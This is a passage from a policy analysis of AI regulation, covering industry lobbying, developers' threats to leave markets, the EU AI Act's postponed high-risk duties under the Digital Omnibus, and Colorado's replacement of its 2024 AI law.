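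Supporters of "evidence-based" AI policy would delay new rules, or at least the most demanding ones. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in 2024 that governments should keep the existing regime until they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. A group of 17 researchers took a milder position the same year, asking for strong evidence of a risk before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Anyone who favours waiting on these grounds has to assume that evidence will arrive before the harm becomes severe and that governments will still be able to act on it.

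*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues against waiting for strong evidence before adopting any AI rules. A record of success can lead people to discount risks, as when the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before it exploded in 1986. The paper separates substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. Weak evidence can be a reason to delay a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules that produce evidence, such as duties to register models, assess their risks and report incidents.

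Process rules could help policymakers in Callander's race by letting them learn sooner, and they usually cost developers less. But developers may still fight these rules hard if they expect the information to lead to stricter ones later. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* replies that any stricter rules would come from policymakers persuaded by the evidence. That is a good democratic defence of disclosure, but it also gives developers a reason to resist beyond the cost of the paperwork.

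### When a threat to leave is credible

Developers can also gain influence by choosing between governments. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes this as two connected games. In the local game, a government regulates activity on its territory. A company can then comply, withdraw from the market, or move the regulated activity abroad while still selling to the same customers. If it moves the activity, the government can tolerate this or extend its rule to conduct abroad.

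Moving is easier for a business that delivers its product online than for one that depends on large physical assets in one country. Google, for example, scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law allowed it, and made the service available in Europe. Governments can close such gaps. In 2018, after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress required American companies to hand over data wherever they keep it.

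Governments also compete with each other. A country with light rules gains jobs and tax revenue from companies that move there, while other countries bear some of the harm. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, whose low taxes and light regulation attracted technology companies and led Luxembourg and the Netherlands to offer similar incentives. In a later summary, they suggested that companies might take Trump's deregulatory order of January 2025 as an invitation to move operations to the United States.

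Threatening to move development abroad gives a developer little leverage if the rule applies to sales. The EU's AI Act covers providers anywhere in the world if their systems affect the EU market, so a developer can't escape it by moving its engineers. Copyright may be an exception. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU. This uncertainty gives companies a reason to train elsewhere.

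When a rule applies to any product sold in a market, wherever the developer is based, the developer can still threaten to withhold its product from that market. The threat is credible if complying would cost the developer more than it earns there. Suppose the developer in the worked example earns 10 in the market before compliance costs. It would leave under the strict rule, which costs 16, but stay under the light rule, which costs 5. If its earnings grew to 20, it would stay under either rule. Growth in a market therefore makes the threat to leave less credible, though it also strengthens the developer's lobbying.

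A company's threat to delay a product is more believable than a threat to leave the market, because a delay costs the company less. Apple and Meta both held back AI models from Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation. Officials may also give in to a threat that the company wouldn't carry out, because they can't easily check how much the market is worth to it. Lancieri and colleagues expect most governments to keep separate AI rules, with occasional cooperation, because governments regard AI as strategically important. The researchers also see a risk that companies will play governments off against each other until the rules become weak everywhere.

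### Growth also makes enemies

In the November 2026 US midterm elections, the industry's growth became a political problem for it. Democrats who opposed data centres won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, three states with many such projects, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, the winning candidate for governor had called for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the new senator wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state $3.3 billion. Data centres featured in television advertisements worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

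Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the industry had plenty of money, but its election groups struggled to turn spending into victories. In Callander's terms, growth had added to the industry's money but damaged its message. Coverage can also work against it, because data centres give voters in particular states a local reason to object. The results don't show how many votes the issue decided, and few ballots included a direct question about data centres.

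Hostility to data centres doesn't necessarily become support for rules on frontier AI. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) argued before the elections that the American backlash is overwhelmingly about energy and particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, not about whether the country should lead in developing it. Growth also creates supporters outside the industry. Koonin expects doctors, farmers, software developers and teachers who benefit from AI to make lasting limits on its development politically unsustainable. Restrictions on data centres could still slow frontier developers, which need the computing power, but they wouldn't make any particular model safer.

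Public attention can offset some of the industry's added influence as it grows. If g doubles to 2, the developer would gain 10 from repeal of the light rule and the rule-maker would lose 8, so the rule would be repealed. But the rule survives if the same growth makes voters care enough to raise w, the weight on public benefit, from 0.5 to 0.67.

Growth can also divide the industry. As more companies build on AI, those that train models and those that adapt them may want different rules, and newcomers may oppose standards that suit the leaders. AI companies and their backers already fund rival election groups, and Callander hopes regulators can encourage such divisions. With g at 2 and w still at 0.5, the light rule survives if rival companies are willing to apply pressure of just 2 to keep it.

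## European Union: the AI Act's high-risk duties postponed before they applied

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start at different times, which gives companies several chances to press for changes before they have to comply. In July 2025, companies asked for a delay to the duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. The general-purpose duties started on time a month later, but the main high-risk duties will not start before December 2027.

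### What the Act requires, and when

An AI system can count as high-risk because of what people use it for, such as choosing between job applicants, or because it is a safety component in a product such as a toy or a lift. The company that provides it must manage its risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate and secure. The company must check that the system meets these requirements before selling it, in some cases with an independent testing body, and must report serious incidents afterwards. Fines under the Act can reach €35 million or 7% of global turnover, according to TechRepublic's *EU Will Not Delay AI Act By Two Years*.

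Most companies that provide high-risk systems are not frontier developers, whose models fall under separate duties. A frontier developer has both sets of duties if it also sells a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool built on its own model.

Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act facing an uncertain future* (2025) describes the Act's original staggered timetable. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law from the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, sets the new dates.

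| Duties | Original start | Start after the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI; staff literacy in AI | 2 February 2025 | Same date, but a softer literacy duty |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Same date |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Same date for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
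| High-risk systems in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate imagery | None | 2 December 2026 |

### From "no pause" to a postponement

On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of major European companies published an open letter asking the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that several EU governments also wanted a pause. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, rejected the idea on 4 July, saying there would be "no grace period" and "no pause".

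The transcript of that briefing, the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), gave companies reason to doubt that this was final. Regnier said that the deadlines were in a legal text and that the Commission could do very little about them. Yet the Commission proposes changes to EU law, and in the same answer he mentioned a package to simplify digital rules later that year. He also did not contradict Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, when a journalist asked about an interview with her. She had reportedly said that the Commission would decide on a delay the following month, and that companies should have a year to comply once the technical standards were ready.

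*EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (Euronews, 2025) reported that a Commission official told members of the European Parliament in September that an "overall moratorium" was not on the table. That remained true in a narrow sense, since the Commission's proposal of 19 November would delay the high-risk duties but leave most of the Act's timetable alone. By then, a company that had trusted the July statement would have spent several months preparing for a deadline that the Commission wanted to move.

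According to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2025), the Polish government proposed considering a "stop the clock" law for the AI Act, like the one that had recently delayed EU duties on companies' sustainability reporting. Such a precedent makes a law easier to revise, because officials have a tested procedure and a ready justification. National leaders had also instructed the Commission to simplify EU law in general. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council's announcement of its final vote, the Commission has proposed ten simplification packages since February 2025, on subjects from agriculture to chemicals.

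Parliament and the Council both supported postponement, but they did not reach the deal expected in late April 2026 because they disagreed about AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. They agreed on 7 May and aimed to adopt the law before 2 August, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* (2026). After votes on 16 and 29 June, the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. The approaching deadline probably weakened the position of those opposing particular changes, since holding out risked letting the duties start before companies had the standards they needed.

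### A trigger or a fixed date

The European Commission's original proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025), tied the start of the duties to a Commission decision confirming that standards, guidelines or other support were available, rather than setting a fixed delay. Providers of stand-alone systems would have had six months from that decision to comply, and providers of systems in products would have had 12. If the decision never came, the duties would have started on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

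Parliament and the Council removed the trigger and made these latest possible dates the fixed start dates. The duties therefore start 16 months later than originally scheduled for stand-alone systems and 12 months later for systems in products. Under the Commission's version, a decision on 1 December 2026 would have started the duties for stand-alone systems on 1 June 2027, six months earlier than under the final law.

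The trigger would have given companies a reason to wait. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called it a "moving target" for businesses. A company that did not know the start date could have put off spending until the Commission's decision, which could have left it as little as six months to do the work. The trigger would also have created new opportunities to press for delay, because companies help write European standards and the Commission alone would have judged whether the available support was good enough. The latest possible start dates limited how much delay anyone could gain.

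With a fixed date, companies can plan their spending, and the more they spend before that date, the less they would gain from another postponement. But the duties will start whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are still missing in mid-2027, companies can repeat the argument that worked in 2025. The law's preamble says that the Commission should have supporting measures in place "in due time" to avoid further delays, but the preamble is not binding. Some of the help will come late even if the Commission meets its deadlines. Its guidance on how providers should monitor systems after sale is due on 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for stand-alone systems begin.

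A second postponement would need another amending law, which is a real obstacle. But, as in the worked example, a single law that gets past this obstacle can make many changes at once. The Digital Omnibus contains 43 numbered changes to the AI Act, many of them unrelated to dates.

### Systems that may never have to comply

The postponement may permanently exempt some systems. The original Act already exempted high-risk systems that were on the market when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly, so postponing the duties also postponed this cut-off. The final law also makes clear that once one unit of a system is on the market, the provider can keep selling units of the same type and model under the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

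Hiring software that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 may stay outside the AI Act indefinitely if nobody alters it substantially, according to Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act and is quoted in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that this gives companies a reason to launch early, especially with riskier systems, which carry the most duties.

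These warnings date from April 2026 and are predictions about what companies might do. How many systems are exempt will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. AI products change often, so a provider that wanted to keep the exemption might have to stop improving its product while competitors improved theirs. The exemption is most useful to providers of systems that stay the same for years.

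### The case for the delay

The Act states its requirements in general terms and relies on technical standards for the details. A provider can show that it complies by following the official standards. If they aren't available, it has to prove that it meets each requirement without knowing what evidence the authorities will accept. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were late in writing these standards. At the July 2025 briefing, a journalist said that the standards were not expected until the summer of 2026, which would have left companies weeks at most before the deadline.

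Other preparations were behind schedule. Member states had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the Act and the independent bodies that would test some systems. In November 2025 the Commission was still working on guidelines on which systems are high-risk and how to meet the requirements. In the preamble to the final law, EU lawmakers argue that starting the duties in August 2026 under these conditions would have raised companies' costs too much to justify keeping that date. They add that the amendments do not reduce the protection the Act is meant to provide. The Commission estimated that its whole proposal would save businesses and public bodies between €297 million and €433 million.

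This is a strong argument against starting the duties in August 2026. A company that had tried in good faith to prepare could still have lacked a standard to follow or a body to test its product. The delay also helped small companies, which can least afford to work out the requirements themselves. But governments caused part of the problem. The member states that had been slow to appoint authorities sat in the Council that approved the delay, so their lateness helped justify relaxing a duty they were supposed to enforce.

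Late standards explain why the duties needed a later start, but not why systems launched in the meantime should be permanently exempt. The Commission carried out no impact assessment because, it said, the amendments were technical and left no real policy options to compare. But legislators could have chosen among several lengths of delay, and could have required systems launched during the extra months to comply later.

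In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act's main faults lie in its design and that most of the revision's changes are cosmetic. The standards have to cover very different fields, so one that works in healthcare may be almost useless in law enforcement. Qualified testing bodies are scarce, and a company may need one that is competent under several EU laws. A provider without a usable standard in 2026 could still lack one at the new deadline.

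Raposo also rejects the idea that easing these burdens would have sacrificed fundamental rights to industry. In her view, rules that are hard to understand are applied unevenly and favour companies with the most lawyers, money and time. Her criticism suggests that, if the standards were late because the task was too broad, the extra time before the new dates may not be enough to finish them.

### What the lobbying evidence can show

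*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, is the most detailed attempt to trace the revision to lobbying. The two groups, which campaign against corporate influence on politics, compared the Commission's proposals with statements from technology companies and their trade associations. Of the eight changes they covered, three concerned the AI Act and five concerned privacy and data protection rules, which the Commission wanted to amend through a separate law.

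The delay closely resembles what industry had requested. The trade association DigitalEurope had asked for high-risk duties to start at least 12 months after the standards were published. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include large technology companies, made a similar request. Meta wanted to pause the Act's implementation and enforcement altogether. The table tracks the three AI Act changes through to the final law.

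| Subject | What industry asked for | What the Commission proposed | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | At least 12 months after standards or guidance | 6 or 12 months after confirmation that support is available, with latest dates | The latest dates |
| Public registration of systems in high-risk fields that their providers consider low-risk | No registration | No registration | Registration with fewer details |
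| Use of sensitive personal data to detect bias | Permission for all AI systems | Permission where necessary | Permission where strictly necessary, and only for biases likely to cause serious harm |

Providers can decide for themselves that a system in a high-risk field does only a minor task and is therefore exempt from the main duties. Registration in the public database lets outsiders see who has made that decision. The Commission proposed removing the registration requirement, as industry wanted, but Parliament and the Council kept it. They also scaled back the proposal on sensitive data. Observers therefore cannot reliably predict the final law from a close match between a lobbying paper and the Commission's draft.

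Even at the proposal stage, a match between a request and a change shows that the change suits the companies that asked for it, but not that they caused it. The standards were late, and officials could have chosen the same remedy without being asked. The industry statements on the AI Act came from the 513 responses to the Commission's own call for evidence, so some overlap was almost inevitable. The comparison also does not count the requests that the Commission refused, such as Meta's for a general pause, so it cannot show how often lobbying succeeds. And large technology companies were not always the main force behind a change that helped them. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl think that insurers' lobbying mattered most for the privacy change on automated decisions about people.

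The two groups also report that the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose by about a third, from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. Like the totals American companies disclose, these figures cover lobbying on far more than AI rules.

Evidence about access to officials is more telling. Soares cites another analysis by the two groups, which found that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. At one "reality check" on simplification, the organisers used electronic polls to ask which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry", a question that invited only reasons to loosen the rules. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory described a consultation with 11 or 12 participants, all but one of them from industry. These accounts come from critics of the Commission, but they describe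 a process that would have favoured companies even if they had not spent more.

American technology companies pressed for delay, but so did European companies and member states. The July letter came from European companies, which could describe the issue as one of European competitiveness. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl say the Trump administration backed the technology industry's year-long campaign. They don't separate its influence from that of European governments and companies, and since all of them wanted a delay, it's impossible to tell from the outcome whose pressure mattered.

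The final law gave machinery manufacturers more than the Commission had proposed by taking machinery out of the AI Act's direct reach. Industry groups had argued that products already covered by their own safety laws should not also fall under the Act. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, had told Soares that moving AI rules into those laws could delay standards and loosen regulation. In exchange for the change, the Commission must write matching requirements into EU machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. How much this relaxes the rules will depend on what the Commission writes.

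### The duties that held

The duties on general-purpose models are the most useful comparison, because the July 2025 letter asked to delay them too. They took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Digital Omnibus left them in place. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) stressed that the revision neither suspends the Act nor deregulates AI wholesale.

There was little time to postpone these duties, which were due to start 30 days after the chief executives published their letter. The Digital Omnibus later took eight months to pass. The duties were also easier to accept at first because the Act's fines did not yet apply to providers of general-purpose models. Companies could no longer complain that they had nothing to follow after 10 July, when the Commission received the final version of a code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the duties. According to King & Spalding (2025), 13 independent experts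 drafted it with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and civil society groups. It covers transparency, copyright, and safety measures for the models that pose the greatest risks.

The code arrived late, just over three weeks before the duties began, and companies had pressed for more time. The Commission refused to move the legal deadline but offered some flexibility on the code. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* (2025) reported that it was considering delaying the code's implementation until the end of 2025. At the July briefing, Regnier said that the Commission was open to discussing when signatories would have to start following the code. The Commission could make this concession without Parliament or the Council, and could still tell companies that the law itself had not changed.

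The Digital Omnibus did weaken the code in one respect, by removing the Commission's power under the original Act to give a code of practice general validity across the EU. The official reason is that such codes have limited legal effect and do not need this kind of approval. Providers can still rely on a code that has passed the Commission's assessment, but the Commission has lost one way to extend a code beyond the companies that sign it.

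Legislators also softened one duty that already applied. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff were literate in AI. The Commission had wanted to go further and replace this with a duty on governments and itself to encourage literacy. A year of compliance did little to reduce what companies could save from a weaker rule, because much of the cost comes from training new staff and updating courses, which they have to keep doing.

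### The powers and bans that grew

Parliament and the Council added two bans to the Commission's proposal, one on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent and one on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the first ban if it sells a system for producing such images, or if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get them from its system and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against this. A user breaks the ban by using a system to produce such images.

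According to Soares, the Council had wanted the intimate-image ban to start around February 2027, while McNamara hoped for July 2026. They settled on 2 December 2026. Legislators also cut the Commission's proposed grace period for marking AI-generated content from six months to four. These changes show that legislators under pressure to simplify could still add duties and bring dates forward. The ban had the advantage of addressing a visible harm with identifiable victims, and a provider that already has good safeguards has little to gain by fighting it. The ban's effect is hard to predict. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe warned during the negotiations that the drafts did not make clear what counted as an effective safeguard, and that checking consent could itself create privacy risks. The final law partly answers the first concern by tying adequate safeguards to the state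 of the art.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained what Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) calls "significantly expanded supervisory powers". It is now solely responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect a company's premises, demand access to its systems and impose fines. A company that refuses to cooperate can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The Commission had planned to define these powers later in secondary rules, but Parliament and the Council wrote them into the Act, so the Commission can't reduce them on its own.

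The AI Office can use these powers only if it has enough staff. In its proposal, the European Commission estimated that the new tasks would require the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work. The final law requires adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process. Because supervision is concentrated in the AI Office, national authorities can't take over a case if the Office decides not to act. They can ask it to investigate, and it then has four months to say whether it will act or explain why not. This makes it harder for enforcement to lapse without at least other regulators noticing.

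## Colorado: a law delayed and then replaced before it took effect

In May 2024, Colorado became the first US state to enact a broad law on AI, Senate Bill 24-205. Legislators postponed the law by five months and then replaced it in May 2026, less than seven weeks before companies would have had to comply. The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the original law's central duty to take reasonable care that AI systems do not discriminate. The EU also postponed its high-risk duties but kept most of them.

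### What the 2024 law required

The law covered "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Like the EU's high-risk duties, it applied mostly to companies other than frontier developers. It placed duties on developers, who build or sell such systems, and on deployers, who use them, such as employers that screen job applicants. Both had to protect people from foreseeable discrimination by the systems, intended or not.

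The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists steps that would count as reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. Deployers would run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact and review each system every year. They would also tell people about the system's role in a decision, let them correct wrong data and offer an appeal to a human where technically feasible. Developers would give deployers the information needed for impact assessments, publish a summary of their high-risk systems and report risks of discrimination to the state attorney general within 90 days. Only the attorney general could enforce the law.

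### A signature and a request for changes

Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and main sponsor, had worked with a Connecticut senator on matching bills for the two states. According to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, Connecticut's governor threatened to veto his state's bill as Colorado's neared its final votes. Colorado Governor Jared Polis's administration wanted Rodriguez to settle for a task force. Rodriguez went ahead with the bill, which passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7.

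Some people at the state Capitol expected Polis to veto it. Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* reported that he signed it on 17 May "with reservations" and criticised its "complex compliance regime" in a letter. He had already told reporters that the 2026 start would leave "ample time for any improvements", according to The Colorado Sun (2024). Richards (2024), of the US Chamber of Commerce, thought the signing statement "sounded more like a veto".

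Business groups responded to the invitation within a week. In AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), trade associations thanked Polis for his concerns and told him that most of their own had not been addressed. About 200 technology executives and venture capitalists then complained to state officials, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported in June. Dan Caruso, an investor who signed their letter, feared that the law would drive investment away and could burden even a grocery shop that uses AI in its tills. Two other signatories had founded the start-up programme Techstars with Polis.

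On 13 June, less than four weeks after the signing, Polis, Rodriguez and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised to revise the law. They planned to narrow the definition of high-risk systems, focus on developers instead of small companies that use their software, and replace advance disclosure with investigations after the fact. Consumers would appeal to the attorney general instead of to the company. The three also said they were open to delaying the law. Before the bill passed, Weiser's office had testified that the safeguards in it might be too weak.

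The governor and the Senate majority leader had publicly called for changes to the law. This made it easier to revise, because officials who have already described a law as flawed lose little reputation by changing it.

In December 2024, a lawyer for three business associations presented the state's AI task force with *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024). His slides began with the officials' June statement. He asked for narrower definitions, an end to mandatory self-reporting, a chance to correct violations before facing penalties, and the change to the right of appeal that the officials had proposed.

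Some companies welcomed the law. Workday, which sells hiring software, called it "a critical first step" but agreed that it needed improvement. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said the bill originated in model legislation written by a company in that industry. Workday said it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado.

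### From postponement to repeal

Colorado legislators agreed to delay the state's AI law before they could agree on a replacement. They did neither in the 2025 regular session, though The Denver Gazette reported talk of a special session as it ended. In August, TechFreedom's letter to state policymakers, *Please Pause and Improve Colorado’s AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025), argued for a pause, citing Polis's and Weiser's interest in revisiting the law. On 28 August, after a special session, the state moved the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado*.

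Public bodies also use AI systems, and some of their leaders objected to the cost. In January 2026, Complete Colorado (2026) quoted a letter's complaint about implementation costs "at a time of serious budget constraints". Vanessa Rutledge of the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank, named three mayors among those asking for changes. Over the following months, a task force convened by the governor worked out a replacement.

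Before legislators had a bill to vote on, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block the 2024 law. Among other things, it argued that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reported. Polis had criticised the law to get it amended, as had Weiser, the official xAI was suing, and the complaint quoted their concerns, according to News From The States.

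The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side after a presidential order called for challenges to state AI laws. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee because it would require companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race or sex while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines because legislators might change the law. A magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that the order protected companies from penalties for anything they did until 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction. According to HR Dive (2026), once Colorado adopted rules under the old law or new legislation, xAI would have 28 days to file for that injunction or amend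 its complaint.

The order weakened the position of anyone who preferred the 2024 law to the replacement. Before the order, they could have blocked a new bill and let the 2024 law take effect on 30 June. Afterward, the 2024 law would still have taken effect if they had blocked the bill, but without enforcement, at least for a time.

Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). These margins suggest broad agreement, but they also reflect how little value there was by then in keeping the original law.

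### The two laws side by side

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences an important decision about a person. The table compares the 2024 duties with those in the enacted text.

| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination, for developers and deployers | None |
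| Impact assessments | Required of deployers, with a risk programme and annual reviews | None |
| Developers' information for deployers | Documentation, including what an impact assessment needs | Intended and harmful uses, types of training data, known limits, instructions and material updates |
| Public summary of systems and risks | Developers and deployers | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
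| Notice to consumers | When the system plays a substantial part in a decision | Before use, with an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
| Correcting personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Appeal | Human review, if technically feasible | Human review, as far as commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to correct a violation |

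Developers must still document their systems and tell deployers about important changes, and they must keep records for at least three years. These duties apply only if the developer sold, marketed or configured the system for such decisions. The new law excludes general chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for these decisions and the provider's usage policy forbids using them that way. A frontier developer can therefore keep its general-purpose chatbot outside the law, but not a hiring tool that it sells.

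The changes to the duties match much of what Champoux had requested. Companies no longer have to report themselves, and they get a chance to correct violations. As in the EU, the match doesn't prove that the requests caused the changes, especially since state officials had made some of the same proposals.

### What the law's defenders kept

Scherer had warned in 2024 that the officials' proposals would "completely neuter the law", and complained that they came before a task force with labour and consumer members had met. The right to a human appeal is the clearest sign that labour and consumer groups had influence. The final law kept an appeal to the company, although Polis, Weiser, Rodriguez and the business associations had all proposed sending consumers to the attorney general instead.

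The new law also requires the reviewer to have training and the authority to overturn the decision, to consider the available evidence, and not to simply default to the system's output. In 2024, the Colorado Technology Association had objected that people could appeal any decision they disliked. The new law allows an appeal whenever the system materially influenced an adverse decision, but the association supported the law anyway.

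Another provision stops developers and deployers from using contracts to pass on the cost of their own unlawful discrimination. State discrimination law continues to apply, and a court would divide fault between the developer and the deployer based on how much each contributed. The new law also omits the 2024 law's exemption for small businesses, which Scherer had criticised as far too broad.

At a Senate hearing on 5 May, 12 of the 23 witnesses supported the bill, ten wanted amendments and one was neutral, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026). Supporters of the compromise included the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and a disability coalition as well as the Colorado Technology Association. Those seeking amendments included the state Chamber of Commerce, a start-up lobby, two labour groups and Consumer Reports. The record doesn't describe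 the amendments they wanted, but these groups are unlikely to have wanted the same ones.

Associations of hospitals and school executives also supported the bill, and both sectors received special treatment. Schools can meet the bill's requirements largely through their existing procedures for student records. Most health-care organisations are exempt, but they must still follow the rules on employment decisions, give patients a general notice and provide explanations about eligibility for financial help. Such exemptions can make a rule more stable because exempt organisations have less reason to press for its repeal, but they also leave some people with fewer rights.

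### Retreat or repair

A news report carried by ArcaMax called the new law a "significant rewrite, and weakening" of the old one. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argued instead that the state had shifted its attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said the second gave consumers meaningful protection without hampering developers.

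The argument that the new law repaired the old one is strongest on individual rights, where the new law is more specific about explanations and human review. But the new law drops the requirement that companies look for discrimination before anyone complains. A rejected job applicant can use the new rights to find a mistake in their own file, but not to discover that the system rejects older applicants more often, which an impact assessment might have revealed.

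The old law's vagueness was a good reason to define its terms more clearly, but it doesn't explain why legislators removed the duty of care, the assessments and the reports altogether.

Legislators did add duties in a separate chatbot law passed in the same session. It keeps the 2024 law's requirement that companies tell people when they are talking to an AI system, and adds protections for teenagers and procedures for users at risk of suicide, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

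### Whether waiting paid

Polis signed the law but asked for it to be amended, so companies could see that the version they were preparing for might never apply. Like the developer in the worked example, a company that expected a relaxation could have prepared the notices, documents and human review process that both laws require, and postponed the impact assessments. It would have avoided an expense that turned out to be unnecessary.

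There appears to be no public evidence on how many companies waited. In April 2026, the law firm Proskauer advised employers to prepare as though the law would start on 30 June, while watching for changes that might spare them from it. Law firms tend to give cautious advice, so this is weak evidence of what their clients did. Companies that weren't ready had another excuse, since the attorney general had not yet adopted detailed rules.

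Polis had reservations about the bill but said he was comfortable with it because of its late start. Connecticut's bill failed after its governor threatened a veto, and Colorado's might have failed the same way with an earlier start. If so, the late start made the law possible, but it also gave opponents time to remove much of it. The 2026 version is still better for consumers than no law.

### The next deadline

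Pressure for delay resumed within months. The attorney general published draft rules for the new law in August 2026, and in October Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other business groups had objected that the timetable was too tight. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted businesses to have at least 12 months to comply after the final rules were published, or else a grace period or staged deadlines, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

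Weiser kept the January date but said his office would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. In this case, companies wanted a firmer commitment. Crenshaw replied that such a statement doesn't bind future enforcement, and asked Weiser to write the leniency into the rules if he couldn't extend the deadline.

The draft rules also show how much a law's strength can depend on its details. One draft rule would presume that a system influenced a decision if a reviewer saw its output and reached the same conclusion. Crenshaw objected that the reviewer might have reached that conclusion independently. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations argued that the drafts still left companies ways to avoid responsibility.

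Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the lawsuit could still delay the law's start. But companies would gain less from a delay than they did in the EU, where systems launched before the new deadline may stay exempt. Colorado's law covers every relevant decision made from January 2027, however old the system is.

Enforcement may be a greater weakness. For the first fiscal year, legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the new law, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. From 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many companies it has allowed to correct violations, so a lapse in enforcement should be visible. Both this duty and companies' right to a correction period expire on 1 January 2030, which will make the law stricter for companies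 but its enforcement harder for the public to monitor.

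## California and New York: laws written to survive a veto

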